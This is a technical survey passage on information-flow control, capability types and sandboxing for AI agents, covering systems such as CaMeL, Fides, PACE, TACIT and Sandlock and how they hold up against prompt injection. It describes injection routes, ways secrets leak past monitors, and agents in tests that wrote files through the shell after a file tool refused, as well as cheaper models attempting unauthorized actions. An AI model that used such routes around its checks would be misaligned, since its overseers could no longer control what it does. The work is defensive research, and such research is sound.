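Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, report CaMeL's completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. Later tests produced quite different figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) reran CaMeL on the whole benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, ran it on the banking tasks with two models, with and without its policies. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) used newly generated attacks, of which 17.5% succeeded against an undefended agent. Li and colleagues included CaMeL in their tests of PACE and reported the most successful type of attack for each of three models.

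| Test of CaMeL | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *SecureClaw*, all of AgentDojo | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies on | 0 of 588 | 38% |
| Garby and colleagues, banking, policies off | 5 of 622 | 69% |
| *The Devil is in the Context*, generated attacks | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| Li and colleagues, AgentDojo, three models | 0.3%, 28%, 36% | 35%, 60%, 57% |

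These tests used different models, attacks and adapters, so the rows don't all measure the same thing. The two banking rows are the most informative pair because only the policies differ. The policies blocked the last few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half.

Few attacks succeeded without policies because about two-thirds of the banking attacks needed a tool call that the user's task would never include. A fixed plan stops such attacks without any tags. This protection failed in one task, where the user asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file precisely. The planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and called the matching tool, so the file's author could choose the agent's actions.

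The protection can also fail when several agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL without data policies. The user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which included an injected instruction to email it to an outside address. The orchestrator put the summary into a written request to the third agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as the user's words and added a step to send the email.

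Each agent followed its own plan correctly, but untrusted data became a trusted instruction when it passed between them. The remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and keeps the tags attached. On a benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of those attacks evidently didn't exploit the boundary between agents, so the hand-built example is better evidence of the problem than the benchmark.

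Garby and colleagues also found two leaks in the interpreter. When a branch depends on a secret, CaMeL marks the variables it changes as secret, but only if the branch runs. For example, a program can set a variable to true, then change it to false if the account balance is low. If the balance is high, the variable stays true and public, so a later step can use it to send a message that reveals the high balance.

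The other leak comes from the retry loop for failed programs, which runs outside the interpreter. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. An attacker who supplies only data can't write a program that does this, so the planning model would have to produce it. Tallam and Miller describe related leaks through error messages, timing and the number of requests a loop makes, and call for a machine-checked proof of noninterference for CaMeL.

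### How labels combine in Fides

Microsoft's Fides gives the tags a simpler mathematical structure. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The confidentiality label can be the set of people who may read the data. If z is computed from x and y, then:

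integrity(z) = T only if x and y are both T

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo may read a contract, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read a price list. A summary of both may go only to Ben and Cleo. If either document is untrusted, so is the summary. Combining data can therefore add restrictions but not remove them. Fides treats a model's output as a combination of everything in the context, because it can't determine which parts influenced the answer.

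Two basic policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential call only if the agent decided on it in a trusted context and its arguments are trusted. This stops the payment to the wrong supplier, since the agent chose that supplier after reading an untrusted invoice. The second allows a message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents.

The first policy, if applied strictly, would make an agent almost useless after it opened a single email. Fides therefore hides untrusted results in variables, much as CaMeL does, so that the planning model's context stays trusted. Fides's planning model can read a variable's contents, which CaMeL's cannot, but its context then becomes untrusted and the broker limits what it can do next.

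It can also ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as whether any email requests a meeting. The label records that the answer is only yes or no, and a policy may accept it because an attacker controls just one bit. This is reasonable if the bit decides whether to open a calendar, but less so if it decides whether to send money.

Costa and colleagues prove that Fides provides explicit secrecy, but it doesn't provide noninterference, a stronger property. Under explicit secrecy, secrets can't affect public results for any fixed sequence of operations. A secret may still affect which sequence the agent follows, so someone who sees which tools it calls could learn about the secret. Preventing this would mean forbidding nearly all public actions after the agent has read anything secret.

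With policies on, no AgentDojo attack that violated them succeeded, compared with 152 against an undefended agent. This result is partly due to how Costa and colleagues labeled the data, since they marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it. In practice, someone has to label the fields without knowing where attacks will appear. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o when there was no attack.

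| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Fides with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding data in variables recovers part of the loss in every category except travel, where GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks with the reasoning model o1. Better models can't recover all of the loss, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, which the policies are meant to prevent.

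### PACE and its two checks

PACE checks data flow and authority just before each call runs. Li and colleagues argue that reviewing a tool or skill beforehand can't replace this check. Their example is a skill that sends an email whose body the model writes. The skill's code is the same whether its written instructions specify a fixed template or a password from the context, so a reviewer can't tell the safe version from the harmful one by reading the code.

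The data-flow check builds a graph of the known links between earlier data and the proposed call. If a path leads from protected or untrusted data to an unsafe effect, PACE looks for a minimum cut that breaks the path, which usually means blocking the call. It also searches the arguments for protected values, including some encoded forms, but it can miss a secret that the model has paraphrased, translated or split up. The other check compares the call's effects with the capabilities derived from the user's request, and also tests confidentiality and budget.

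Li and colleagues describe two versions. In the certified version, the final form of a call must pass both the data-flow check and the authority check. They prove that known paths from protected data to an unsafe effect stay cut, provided that the graph includes every relevant link. They do not claim noninterference. The version they tested is more permissive because the authority check can restore a call that the data-flow check proposed blocking. This can reopen a path that the data-flow check would have cut, so the proof doesn't cover every call in the experiments.

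Those experiments used eight benchmarks and three models. PACE had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons with other defenses and tied for lowest in 14. On AgentDojo, the most successful type of attack worked in 0%, 5.1% and 8.1% of cases for the three models, compared with 48% to 100% without a defense. PACE reduced task completion by at most three percentage points on the full benchmarks. Its weakest result was on a harder version of InjecAgent, where 31% of attacks still succeeded with one model.

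The comparisons with rival systems need some caution. With one model on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks, Fides allowed 40% of attacks, compared with 19% with no defense, and completed no tasks. These results may reflect a poor fit between Fides and the test setup, since labels and policies have to suit each set of tools.

An ablation study switched parts of PACE on and off in 1,167 cases with a single model. These are some of the results:

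| Parts in use | AgentDojo attacks | AgentDojo tasks | PASB attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 41.4% |
| Data-flow check | 0% | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| Authority check | 0% | 64.6% | 0% |
| All of PACE | 0% | 67.2% | 0% |

The authority check provided most of the security. The data-flow check alone stopped the AgentDojo attacks mainly by halting the agent, and it missed most attacks in PASB, another benchmark. Some partial versions were as secure as the whole system, so the study doesn't show that the combination adds security. On cases from a third benchmark, AgentDyn, the full system cut task completion from 67% to 33%.

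Li and colleagues then ran an adaptive search, in which the attack text changed in response to earlier failures. It succeeded on 21 of 30 targets without a defense and on none with PACE. With only 30 targets, the true success rate against PACE could still be as high as 11%. Every target was an action outside the agent's authority, so the search tested the limit on rights but not whether an attacker could send a secret through a permitted call.

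### A noninterference theorem for agent programs

Garby and colleagues provide the kind of proof that Tallam and Miller had asked for, but for LLMbda, a small programming language that Garby's group introduced in February 2026. An LLMbda program can prompt a model, copy or clear the conversation, and run code that the model writes. Every value carries a label, as does the conversation, and every operation updates the labels.

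The theorem compares two starting points that look the same to an observer who can see only some labels.

- Anything with a hidden label may vary. For an observer of public data, this means the secrets. For an observer of trusted data, it means everything an attacker wrote.
- Everything the observer can see must stay the same, including the visible parts of the program and the conversation. The language model must also be the same, in the sense that it gives each possible reply to a given conversation with the same probability.

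Because models choose words at random, the theorem compares probabilities of outcomes. Let μ₀(q) and μ₁(q) be the probabilities that the two runs finish with an outcome that looks like q to the observer. The theorem guarantees some ω such that, for every q:

μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q), where the values of ω add up to at most 1

If both runs always finish, each set of probabilities adds up to 1, so both equal ω. The observer then sees the same probabilities in either run and learns nothing about the hidden data.

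The guarantee does not cover whether a run finishes, because the interpreter enforces its rules by stopping programs. For example, a program might try to add a message to a public conversation only if a secret is true. The interpreter stops the program if the secret is true and lets it continue otherwise, so anyone who sees whether it finished learns the secret. Requiring a program to be equally likely to finish whether the secret is true or false would rule out this method of enforcement.

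The leak is limited, however. If d₀ and d₁ are the probabilities that the first and second runs don't finish, the total variation distance between the outcomes is at most (d₀ + d₁)/2. If each run fails to finish 2% of the time, the distance is at most 0.02. In CaMeL, an agent's retry loop can repeat a small leak unnoticed. LLMbda prevents this by keeping the loop inside the labelled program.

Useful agents need exceptions to data flow policies. An agent might sort an untrusted email into one of eight categories and put the category in the subject line of its reply, even though the policy requires subject lines to be trusted. LLMbda has an "endorse" operation that relabels the category as trusted. Because there are only eight possible categories, the attacker controls at most three bits of the subject line.

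To limit the effect of such exceptions, LLMbda splits each label into an integrity part and a confidentiality part. Endorsement changes only the integrity part. A second theorem shows that noninterference still holds for secrets, whatever an attacker writes or the program endorses. A careless endorsement can therefore let an attacker choose who gets paid but can't make a secret public.

Garby and colleagues checked the proofs in Lean, and the theorems apply to the interpreter that actually calls the model. But the theorems treat tools and data sources as part of the program, while real ones are outside it. Someone also has to label each source correctly and put the right check on each sensitive tool.

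Randori is an agent written in LLMbda. It develops its program on simulated data until it works, so errors caused by real data can't influence the program. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed 75% with GPT-5.2, compared with 38% for CaMeL with policies. Across three models, it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved the same combination of task and attack, in which the user asks the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file that the attacker has replaced.

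Without endorsement, Randori blocked that attack, but its completion rate fell from 75% to 63% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another. Labels can't separate the genuine file from the forged one if both come from the same untrusted source. An attack of this kind also succeeded in the original CaMeL evaluation, and CaMeL's developers placed it outside their threat model.

### When each step is permitted

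Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which are evident from a single call, from cumulative ones, which depend on earlier steps. The invoice file sent to the auditor was a cumulative violation, because an earlier step had put the private entries in it. Their monitor keeps the ancestry of every file. If a new file z′ comes from inputs z₁ to z_k, then:

ancestry(z′) ⊇ ancestry(z₁) ∪ … ∪ ancestry(z_k)

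This may overstate what the file contains, but it keeps every sensitive source among the recorded inputs. The monitor returns a verdict of allowed, violation or unknown. When it blocked violations and unknown cases, one agent's rate of harmful effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Tracking the ancestry of data doesn't catch combinations of actions that are harmful because of their total. Three payments may each be small enough to be allowed but together exceed a daily limit, even if all their details come from trusted sources. A broker can detect this only if it keeps a record of earlier payments. AgentCap can forbid combinations of capabilities, which covers a few such cases, but only those the policy's author thought of.

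CCG, an experimental authorization system, addresses this by checking the state that would result from a call, given everything the agent has already done. In an August 2026 pilot, its developer ran four attacks and four similar legitimate tasks on simulated email, server, code and payment services. All four attacks succeeded without a check. When a broker judged each call separately, three succeeded and the model abandoned the fourth on its own. None succeeded with CCG, and every legitimate task finished in all three setups. The developer designed both the attacks and the rules, so the pilot illustrates the idea but can't show how often it would work. Such a system also depends on a complete record of past actions, because a payment may look acceptable if the record omits an earlier one.

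### Who may release the data

When a policy blocks a useful call, a person can approve an exception. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue that measurements of how much such defenses limit an agent should account for this. In earlier tests, defended agents that never got human help had completion rates up to 30% lower than undefended agents that could do anything. In practice, many products ask a person to approve every important action. Labels can reduce the number of requests, because the agent needs to ask only when a call would break the policy.

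The agent Prudentia builds on Fides and has access to the policies when it plans. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data instead of approving each call. If an email contains ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. On AgentDojo, Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer interventions than earlier designs.

These tests involved no attacks and assumed that the user would approve whatever was needed. A single endorsement also carries a risk, because if the user overlooks a hidden instruction in the email, the instruction becomes trusted for all later calls. Ten separate approvals would at least give the user a chance to notice the wrong call.

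Kolluri and colleagues don't let the agent request a general release of private data. Whether a release is appropriate depends on the recipient and the purpose, so they ask for approval of the specific call. Their policy allows a message to go to someone outside the data's reader set if the agent was in a trusted context when it decided to send it. This is a form of robust declassification, which means an attacker can't influence the decision to release data. The user's own request is then enough to authorize the release.

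That works for a personal assistant whose user owns all the data, but not for an agent that a whole company shares. Suppose Ana asks such an agent to send her a summary of the contract and the price list. No attacker has influenced her request, but she has no right to read the price list. The company would also have to enforce the rule about recipients, and let only someone who controls the price list make exceptions.

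## Checking agent-written programs before they run

A broker that checks tool calls one at a time may refuse the third call after the first two have taken effect. An agent can instead write a short program that makes many calls, and other software can examine the whole program before any of it runs. In many programming languages, a type checker does this by giving every value a type, such as number or text, and rejecting a program that uses a value in a way its type doesn't allow. If types also record which capabilities a value can reach, the checker can reject a program that might use a right the agent doesn't hold. CaMeL and LLMbda, the language presented in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), also have agents write programs, but they check labels on data while the program runs.

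### Types that record what a value can reach

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents TACIT, a server that runs Scala 3 programs written by agents. Any agent that supports MCP can use it without modification. TACIT relies on capture checking, an experimental Scala 3 feature that adds a set of capabilities to a type. A value of type T^{a, b} is a T that can reach at most the capabilities a and b.

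A function's type also shows the set of capabilities it can reach. A function that takes text and writes it to file f has the type String ->{f} Unit, where Unit means that it returns no useful value. A function of type String -> Int, with nothing attached to the arrow, is called pure because it can reach no capabilities. It can compute a number from text but can't affect anything else.

This program finds the length of a file, and the checker accepts it:

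```
val size = requestFileSystem("project"): fs =>
  val notes = fs.access("notes.txt")
  notes.read().length
```

The first line requests a capability for the project directory and names it fs. Only the indented block may use fs, and the capability expires when the block ends. The block opens a handle to notes.txt and returns the file's length, which is an ordinary number.

A small change makes the checker reject the program:

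```
val later = requestFileSystem("project"): fs =>
  val notes = fs.access("notes.txt")
  () => notes.read().length
```

The last line now returns a function that reads the file when called. That function still holds the file handle, so its type records that it can reach fs. But fs doesn't exist outside the block, so the type of the block's result can't mention it. The compiler therefore reports an error, and nothing runs. The same rule stops a handle from leaving the block inside a list or through an outside variable.

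### Computing with secrets the agent can't see

TACIT uses pure functions to let an agent work with confidential files. When a program reads a file from a protected directory, it receives the text in a wrapper of type Classified[String]. The wrapper's map method applies a function to the text, but only a pure one. Suppose key is a wrapped password and report is a handle to an ordinary file:

```
key.map(s => s.length)          // accepted
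key.map(s => report.write(s))   // rejected
```

The second function can reach `report`, so it isn't pure. The first is acceptable, but its result is also wrapped, so the agent can't get even the length of the password. If the program prints a wrapped value, the agent receives "Classified(****)" and the user sees the real value on a separate channel.

Odersky and colleagues give the example of an agent that summarizes the changes in a set of confidential contracts. The agent's model runs in the cloud, and they assume that an attacker may control it completely. This model writes a program that compares the contracts and passes the differences to a second model, which runs locally and has no tools. The second model's summary comes back wrapped. A malicious clause in a contract could distort the summary, but it couldn't make the agent send the contract anywhere. The firm needs a local model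 that it trusts with the text and that is good enough to summarize it.

### What the safe subset forbids

Ordinary Scala has features that would defeat these checks. For example, a type cast tells the compiler to treat a value as having a different type. An agent could cast the function that writes to report into a pure function and pass it to map. TACIT therefore compiles the agent's code in "safe mode", which forbids:

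- unchecked casts and pattern matches
- annotations that switch off warnings about unchecked code
- reflection, which lets a running program inspect and call code by name
- the module of unsafe operations on capabilities
- global objects and functions that don't themselves meet the safe-mode rules

Exceptions, which interrupt a program when something goes wrong, can carry information out of a function. They are harder to ban because even division by zero causes one. TACIT catches them at run time and turns them into ordinary failure values, which it can wrap like any other secret.

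Libraries sometimes need a forbidden feature for a harmless purpose, such as storing earlier results to save time. A programmer can mark such a library as assumed safe, and the compiler accepts this without checking it. These libraries belong to the trusted computing base, along with the compiler, TACIT's library of about 1,000 lines and the software that runs the compiled code.

Researchers have machine-checked proofs that the basic system of capture types is sound. Odersky and colleagues have not yet proved that safe mode as a whole delivers the properties they need, so the guarantee depends partly on their choice of what to forbid.

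### Leaks and task success

Odersky and colleagues tested whether secrets leak by giving agents a software project with a directory of passwords and confidential documents. They combined each of 12 legitimate tasks with 10 injections, and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain the secrets, sometimes by posing as an administrator. They ran everything twice, once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text.

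| Model | Test | Leaks, wrapped | Leaks, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 120 runs with injections | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 120 runs with injections | 0 | 3 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 11 malicious requests | 0 | 8 |

The zeros are expected, since the agent never receives the secrets in readable form. They are evidence that the software works as intended, and the plain-text results show how much depends on the model when the secrets aren't wrapped. Wrapping the secrets didn't reduce usefulness here. Claude completed 99% of the legitimate tasks with wrapped secrets and 83% without, partly because in the unwrapped case it sometimes stopped to warn the user about an injection it could read.

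The AgentDojo benchmark counted one successful attack in 1,926 runs. In that run, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a review in which the attacker recommended another. How much TACIT reduces task completion is less clear. Odersky and colleagues describe its results as comparable to CaMeL's, but with o4-mini-high, TACIT completed fewer tasks in all four domains, by between 3 and 29 percentage points. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, each system did better in two domains.

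Writing Scala doesn't itself seem to handicap agents. In simulated customer service, three models each scored 0.8 to 3.7 points higher with TACIT than with ordinary tool calls. The compiler's error messages and the more precise descriptions of each tool's results may have helped. Agents had to correct and resubmit at most 8% of their programs in these tests. On 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 resolved 41.7% with TACIT and 43.3% with ordinary tools.

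### Related designs in Haskell and F*

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses Haskell, a language in which a function's type shows whether it can have side effects. The paper's system, ELBA, requires each program an agent writes to have a type the developer chose. For a calculator agent, that type is Int, the type of whole numbers. If a user asks the agent to delete all the files on the server and then compute a factorial, the model may write a program that does both. The checker rejects it because a program that deletes files can't have the type Int.

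Developers can also define their own kinds of effect. In another example, an agent compiles a bibliography and may write only entries that came from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only values of type Trusted Bib, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create them. The agent can still sort and filter the entries, but it can't add made-up ones to the file.

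A program in ELBA can call another agent, and the type checker applies the same limits to that agent's program. The caller can tighten these limits but not loosen them, a restriction much like the Derive rule in CapScope. The developer's own code around the agents must also pass the type checker, whereas TACIT checks only the programs that agents submit.

Zhou and colleagues found that current models resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack tasks even without policies, so they simulated an attack that always fools the model. Whenever a sub-agent read an injection, they replaced its task with the attacker's instructions. Without policies, up to 42% of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, all 735 attacks on each of four models failed, but task completion fell from 67–76% to 40–48%. These policies limit where data may go, and an existing Haskell library enforces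 them while the program runs. The type checker ensures that the agent's code can't bypass that library.

Bastion, an earlier proposal, would have more of its parts formally verified. Omar, Ferris and Madhavapeddy (2024) outline it in *Modularizing Reasoning about AI Capabilities via Abstract Dijkstra Monads*, using F*, a language whose types can express detailed logical conditions. A capability in Bastion is a module that offers a few commands, such as readfile and writefile, and hides how they work. The agent can write programs only by combining these commands.

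To choose the directories an agent may use, a policy starts with the organization's access list. A second AI then proposes directories to remove for the particular task:

allowed = access list \ removals

Because the formula only subtracts, the second AI can make the agent less useful but can't give it more access. Omar and colleagues plan to verify the type checker itself and prove that no hidden route leads to other effects. Their paper describes an early-stage project and reports no experiments.

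### Comparing a skill with what it declares

TACIT and ELBA check programs that an agent writes for one task. Agents also use skills that strangers have written, which usually combine instructions in ordinary language with scripts. In early 2026, Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 then listed on the marketplace for the agent OpenClaw.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, presents SkillFortify, which compares what a skill declares with what it appears to need. It considers eight kinds of resource, including files, the network and the shell (the program that runs typed commands). For each one it uses four levels of access:

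none < read < write < admin

SkillFortify infers a level for each resource from the skill's contents. A web address means at least read access to the network, for example, and a shell command means write access to the shell. The skill passes if, for every resource r:

inferred(r) ≤ declared(r)

The inferred level is meant to be an upper bound on what the skill does, so a skill that passes should stay within its declaration. But the levels are coarse enough that a skill with write access to the network may send data to any address. A skill that declares every resource at the highest level always passes the comparison.

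*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) describes a finer analysis that also records the hosts and file paths each script can reach. In the worked example, a skill declares that it contacts addresses under example.com and reads from a cache directory, but the analysis finds that the skill's script also writes to the cache. The operator can then either add that permission to the declaration or have the script rewritten.

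Some code is too unpredictable to analyse in this way. If a script uses eval, which runs text as code, or starts a program that the analyser hasn't examined, Metere's method assumes that the script could have any effect. This avoids missing an effect, but nearly every skill that contains such code will fail the check.

### A proof about code and a proof about a future sandbox

SkillFortify comes with two theorems about containment. The first, a static theorem, is that if the comparison finds no violation, no operation in the skill's code needs more access than the skill declares. Bhardwaj limits this to the operations that SkillFortify extracts. SkillFortify doesn't extract commands that a script assembles from fragments of text or downloads after installation, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

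The other is what Bhardwaj calls a design theorem. It concerns a sandbox that SkillFortify doesn't yet have. Suppose the sandbox gives skills no ambient authority, makes capabilities unforgeable and checks every action against the declaration. Then for every action a on a resource r:

level needed by a ≤ declared(r)

This would cover the downloaded command too, because the sandbox would check it when it ran. But the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the sandbox checks every action. The theorem is best read as a specification of what engineers have to build and then verify by proof or testing. The refinement proof for seL4 is an example of such verification.

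SkillFortify's test results provide little evidence about either theorem. It detected 250 of 270 malicious skills in a generated benchmark and wrongly flagged none of the 270 harmless ones. A search for known attack patterns detected all 250, and an additional analysis of information flow found no others. Many of the 20 misses involved deceptive names, which analysis of a skill's code can't detect.

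Metere's proof and software also differ. The theorems assume an analyser that never misses an effect, but the published software searches scripts for text patterns, which can miss a function whose name the script assembles as it runs. Another part of the method looks for sequences of calls that change something without a matching approval in the log. The worked example uses a solver to cover 100 calls, but the software tries every sequence. With three capabilities, there are 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of that length, or about 10⁶⁰, so the software can cover only much shorter sessions.

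The main theorem also needs a correction. Metere's definition of containment counts a call outside the declaration as a violation even if the call is refused. Nothing can stop a model from proposing such a call, so the theorem can hold only for calls that run. These gaps matter because a skill with the highest verification level no longer needs a person's approval for irreversible actions within its declaration.

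### Shell commands, instructions and run-time checks

| What the agent uses | What a checker can do beforehand | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A cast or reflection | Reject the program | Trust in the compiler |
| A library marked as safe | Accept the mark | Someone has to verify the library |
| A file path | Require a capability for a directory | Resolve the path and its links at run time |
| A shell command | Require permission to run commands | Limit what the command does |
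| Instructions in ordinary language | Nothing | Check whatever the model does in response |

File paths need a run-time check even in a typed language. In ELBA, a program can't read "/etc/passwd" just by passing that name as text, because the reading function accepts only a Path, an unforgeable capability for part of the file system. But the program can combine a Path with text to name a file below it, and that text might contain ".." or lead to a symbolic link. ELBA therefore finds the file's real location when the program runs and refuses access if it is outside the original directory. TACIT also checks paths at run time.

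Shell commands are a bigger gap. Zhou and colleagues describe a March 2026 fault in Claude Code, which compared only the first command in a chain with its list and so let through forbidden commands that came second. An agent that writes typed programs needs the shell less often, since it can do its calculations in the same language. But a coding agent still has to run the project's tests and build tools, and type checking doesn't cover what those programs do.

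TACIT limits agents to a list of commands, and Odersky and colleagues suggest git diff and sbt, Scala's build tool, as safe entries. But sbt runs code from the project's own build files, so it raises the same problem as pytest. Odersky and colleagues recommend adding a sandbox for important systems.

Types don't describe how a model will respond to a sentence in a skill. Metere therefore treats the model as an adversary and has the harness block any call the skill doesn't declare. TACIT likewise checks only the program, regardless of why the model wrote it. Both approaches limit the harm that instructions can cause without interpreting them, but the model can still cause harm through permitted actions.

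TACIT's guarantee also excludes leaks through timing. For example, a pure function can run longer when a password begins with a certain letter.

A type checker also can't detect what happens after it accepts a program. The user may withdraw permission while the program is running, or another agent may use up a shared budget. Zhou and colleagues suggest that linear types, which require a program to use a value exactly once, could represent one-time approvals. This would stop a program from using an approval twice in one run, but preventing reuse when the program is rerun after a crash would still require a lasting record like CapLease's.

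## Whether the premises hold in running systems

Under the non-amplification theorem, an agent's effects stay within its ceiling if the broker sees every effect, describes each call fully, tests it correctly, narrows rights at every delegation and stays out of the agent's reach. Zhang and Zhang proved this for an abstract broker and left engineers to meet these conditions in practice. Studies from 2026 show that several widely used agent frameworks don't meet them by default.

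### Whether every effect passes through the check

Complete mediation fails if an agent can cause an effect without going through the broker, for example by using a leftover password or a second tool that does the same job. Less obviously, it also fails if every call passes through one point in the software but nothing there checks what the call would do.

In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and Stripe's payments toolkit to see whether ordinary code checks the argument values of each proposed call and refuses anything not permitted. All three toolkits let a developer choose which tools an agent has, but none checks by default whether the agent may use the values it proposes. An agent with a refund tool can therefore propose any well-formed amount. Stripe's toolkit also lets developers limit what its access key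 can do, but it passes on the amount and customer that the model chose. Mellafe Zuvic did not examine Stripe's remote servers, which may add their own checks.

In a demonstration with a simulated merchant, LangChain's standard code ran a malicious call that changed the payout account. ScopeGate refused the same call because the new account wasn't on the operator's list. Developers can add such a check themselves. Mellafe Zuvic presents the findings as gaps in default designs, not as vulnerabilities in particular products. The gap matters more for cheaper models. In a related test of 27 models, the 12 low-cost ones attempted the unauthorized action in an average of 60% of cases, compared with 19% for the 15 flagship models.

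*Delegation Without Trust*, dated August 31, uses broader criteria. It considers four threats: misuse of a legitimate right, reuse of a stolen token, escalation of rights through injected text, and a hijacked sub-agent. From these it derives eight requirements, including rights that narrow at each handoff, tokens tied to their holder, and decisions made outside the model. The researchers ran LangGraph with a script in place of the model, inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the authorization rules of MCP.

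By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen stopped none of the four threats and met none of the eight requirements. MCP fully met one requirement, short-lived tokens, and partly met five. It had no rule requiring rights to narrow at each handoff or requiring a complete audit log. MCP's grades for key rotation, revocation and logging are different in another table in the same paper, so the partial grades are best treated as judgments.

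The same paper tests a broker meant to close these gaps. The broker withstood 11 attacks on its design and rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. In 2,000 simulated delegations, a hijacked sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when agents shared one token. The simulation had delegated 1.5 actions on average, so this result confirms only that the broker enforces its grants. A stolen token still worked if the attacker could also present the victim's identity. None of these tests shows that an agent can't bypass the broker. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells software for this purpose, and they haven't released the broker.

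Li, Huang and colleagues compared agents with operating systems in *Ring-0 by Default* (October 2026). They took 116 mechanisms from operating system textbooks and looked for a counterpart to each in the documentation, source code and research literature on agents, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They used Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor to decide whether an agent enforces a protection.

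| Verdict | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Works essentially as in an operating system | 11 |
| Exists, but relies on the model or on a check that another path avoids | 26 |
| Exists, but works differently | 14 |
| Missing | 65 |

Most of these verdicts come from analyzing designs and documents. Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms in 13 experiments on the three coding agents, all running the same model. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms and made it more precise for seven. The other two mechanisms had been judged missing, but the experiments showed that they exist and are poorly protected.

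The experiments show how mediation can fail even when a tool's own check works. With approvals and sandboxing switched off, Gemini CLI's file tool still refused to write outside the project, but its shell tool could write there. In all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The web-fetching tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI likewise checked the destination, while shell commands did not. In their normal modes, Codex CLI runs under a kernel sandbox and Claude Code asks for approval, so these results apply mainly to users who turn such protections off.

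A proof of complete mediation has to rule out every route around the broker, which is hard for an agent that can start a shell. This is easier if the agent's process can only send messages to the broker, a restriction that seL4 could enforce. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) uses Lean to check its theorems but explicitly assumes that the kernel's hooks catch every relevant event.

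### Rights that sub-agents inherit

The premise about delegation fails if a sub-agent simply receives its parent's rights. Li and colleagues found this in all three coding agents. In 45 runs across the agents' permission modes, a sub-agent could write outside the project exactly when its parent could.

This premise is probably the easiest to prove, because the broker only has to compare two recorded grants. L3M already has a machine-checked proof of it for its running code. But different grants alone don't isolate two agents. Li and colleagues found that a process could read secret keys from the settings of another process under the same user account. A sub-agent with few recorded rights could therefore obtain its parent's keys, unless the two run in separate sandboxes or accounts.

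### Commands that do more than their names suggest

The theorem also requires the broker's description of a call to include every effect of that call, written Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a). Shell commands often violate this. As Bouras and colleagues note, pytest runs project code when it imports the project's modules, and an allowed grep, find or ls may look at files outside the folder an agent has permission to read.

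Operating system confinement can fix this without a broader grant. Suppose the kernel limits a command, and every program it starts, to a set of effects K. If the broker treats the call as a request for all of K, then:

Eff(S, a) ⊆ K = Req(a) ⊆ P

Here P is again the agent's active authority. The broker no longer has to account for how pytest behaves, but the kernel has to enforce K correctly, and K has to be small enough to fit the grant. For the tests in the signing-key example, K could include reading the project and writing to a temporary folder, but not writing under src/ or using the network. The malicious test could then run but could not replace the key. A single sandbox for the whole session would not prevent the replacement, because the patcher has to be able to write under src/, and the tests would have the same access.

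*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a Linux sandbox that can give each command its own limits. It needs no administrator rights and adds about five milliseconds to each command's start. The kernel enforces fixed rules, such as which folders a program may read. A separate supervisor program makes decisions that depend on what the confined program does, such as which address it contacts. The supervisor copies the address, checks the copy and opens the connection itself, so the confined program can't substitute another address after the check. If Sandlock can't make a decision safely, it refuses the operation.

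Pytest ran unmodified under Sandlock once it had access to its temporary folders. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on command names for containment, because a hostile program can rename a forbidden tool or reimplement it. A command name can still be a useful signal. For example, Sandlock can withdraw network access when an agent moves from installing packages to running tests.

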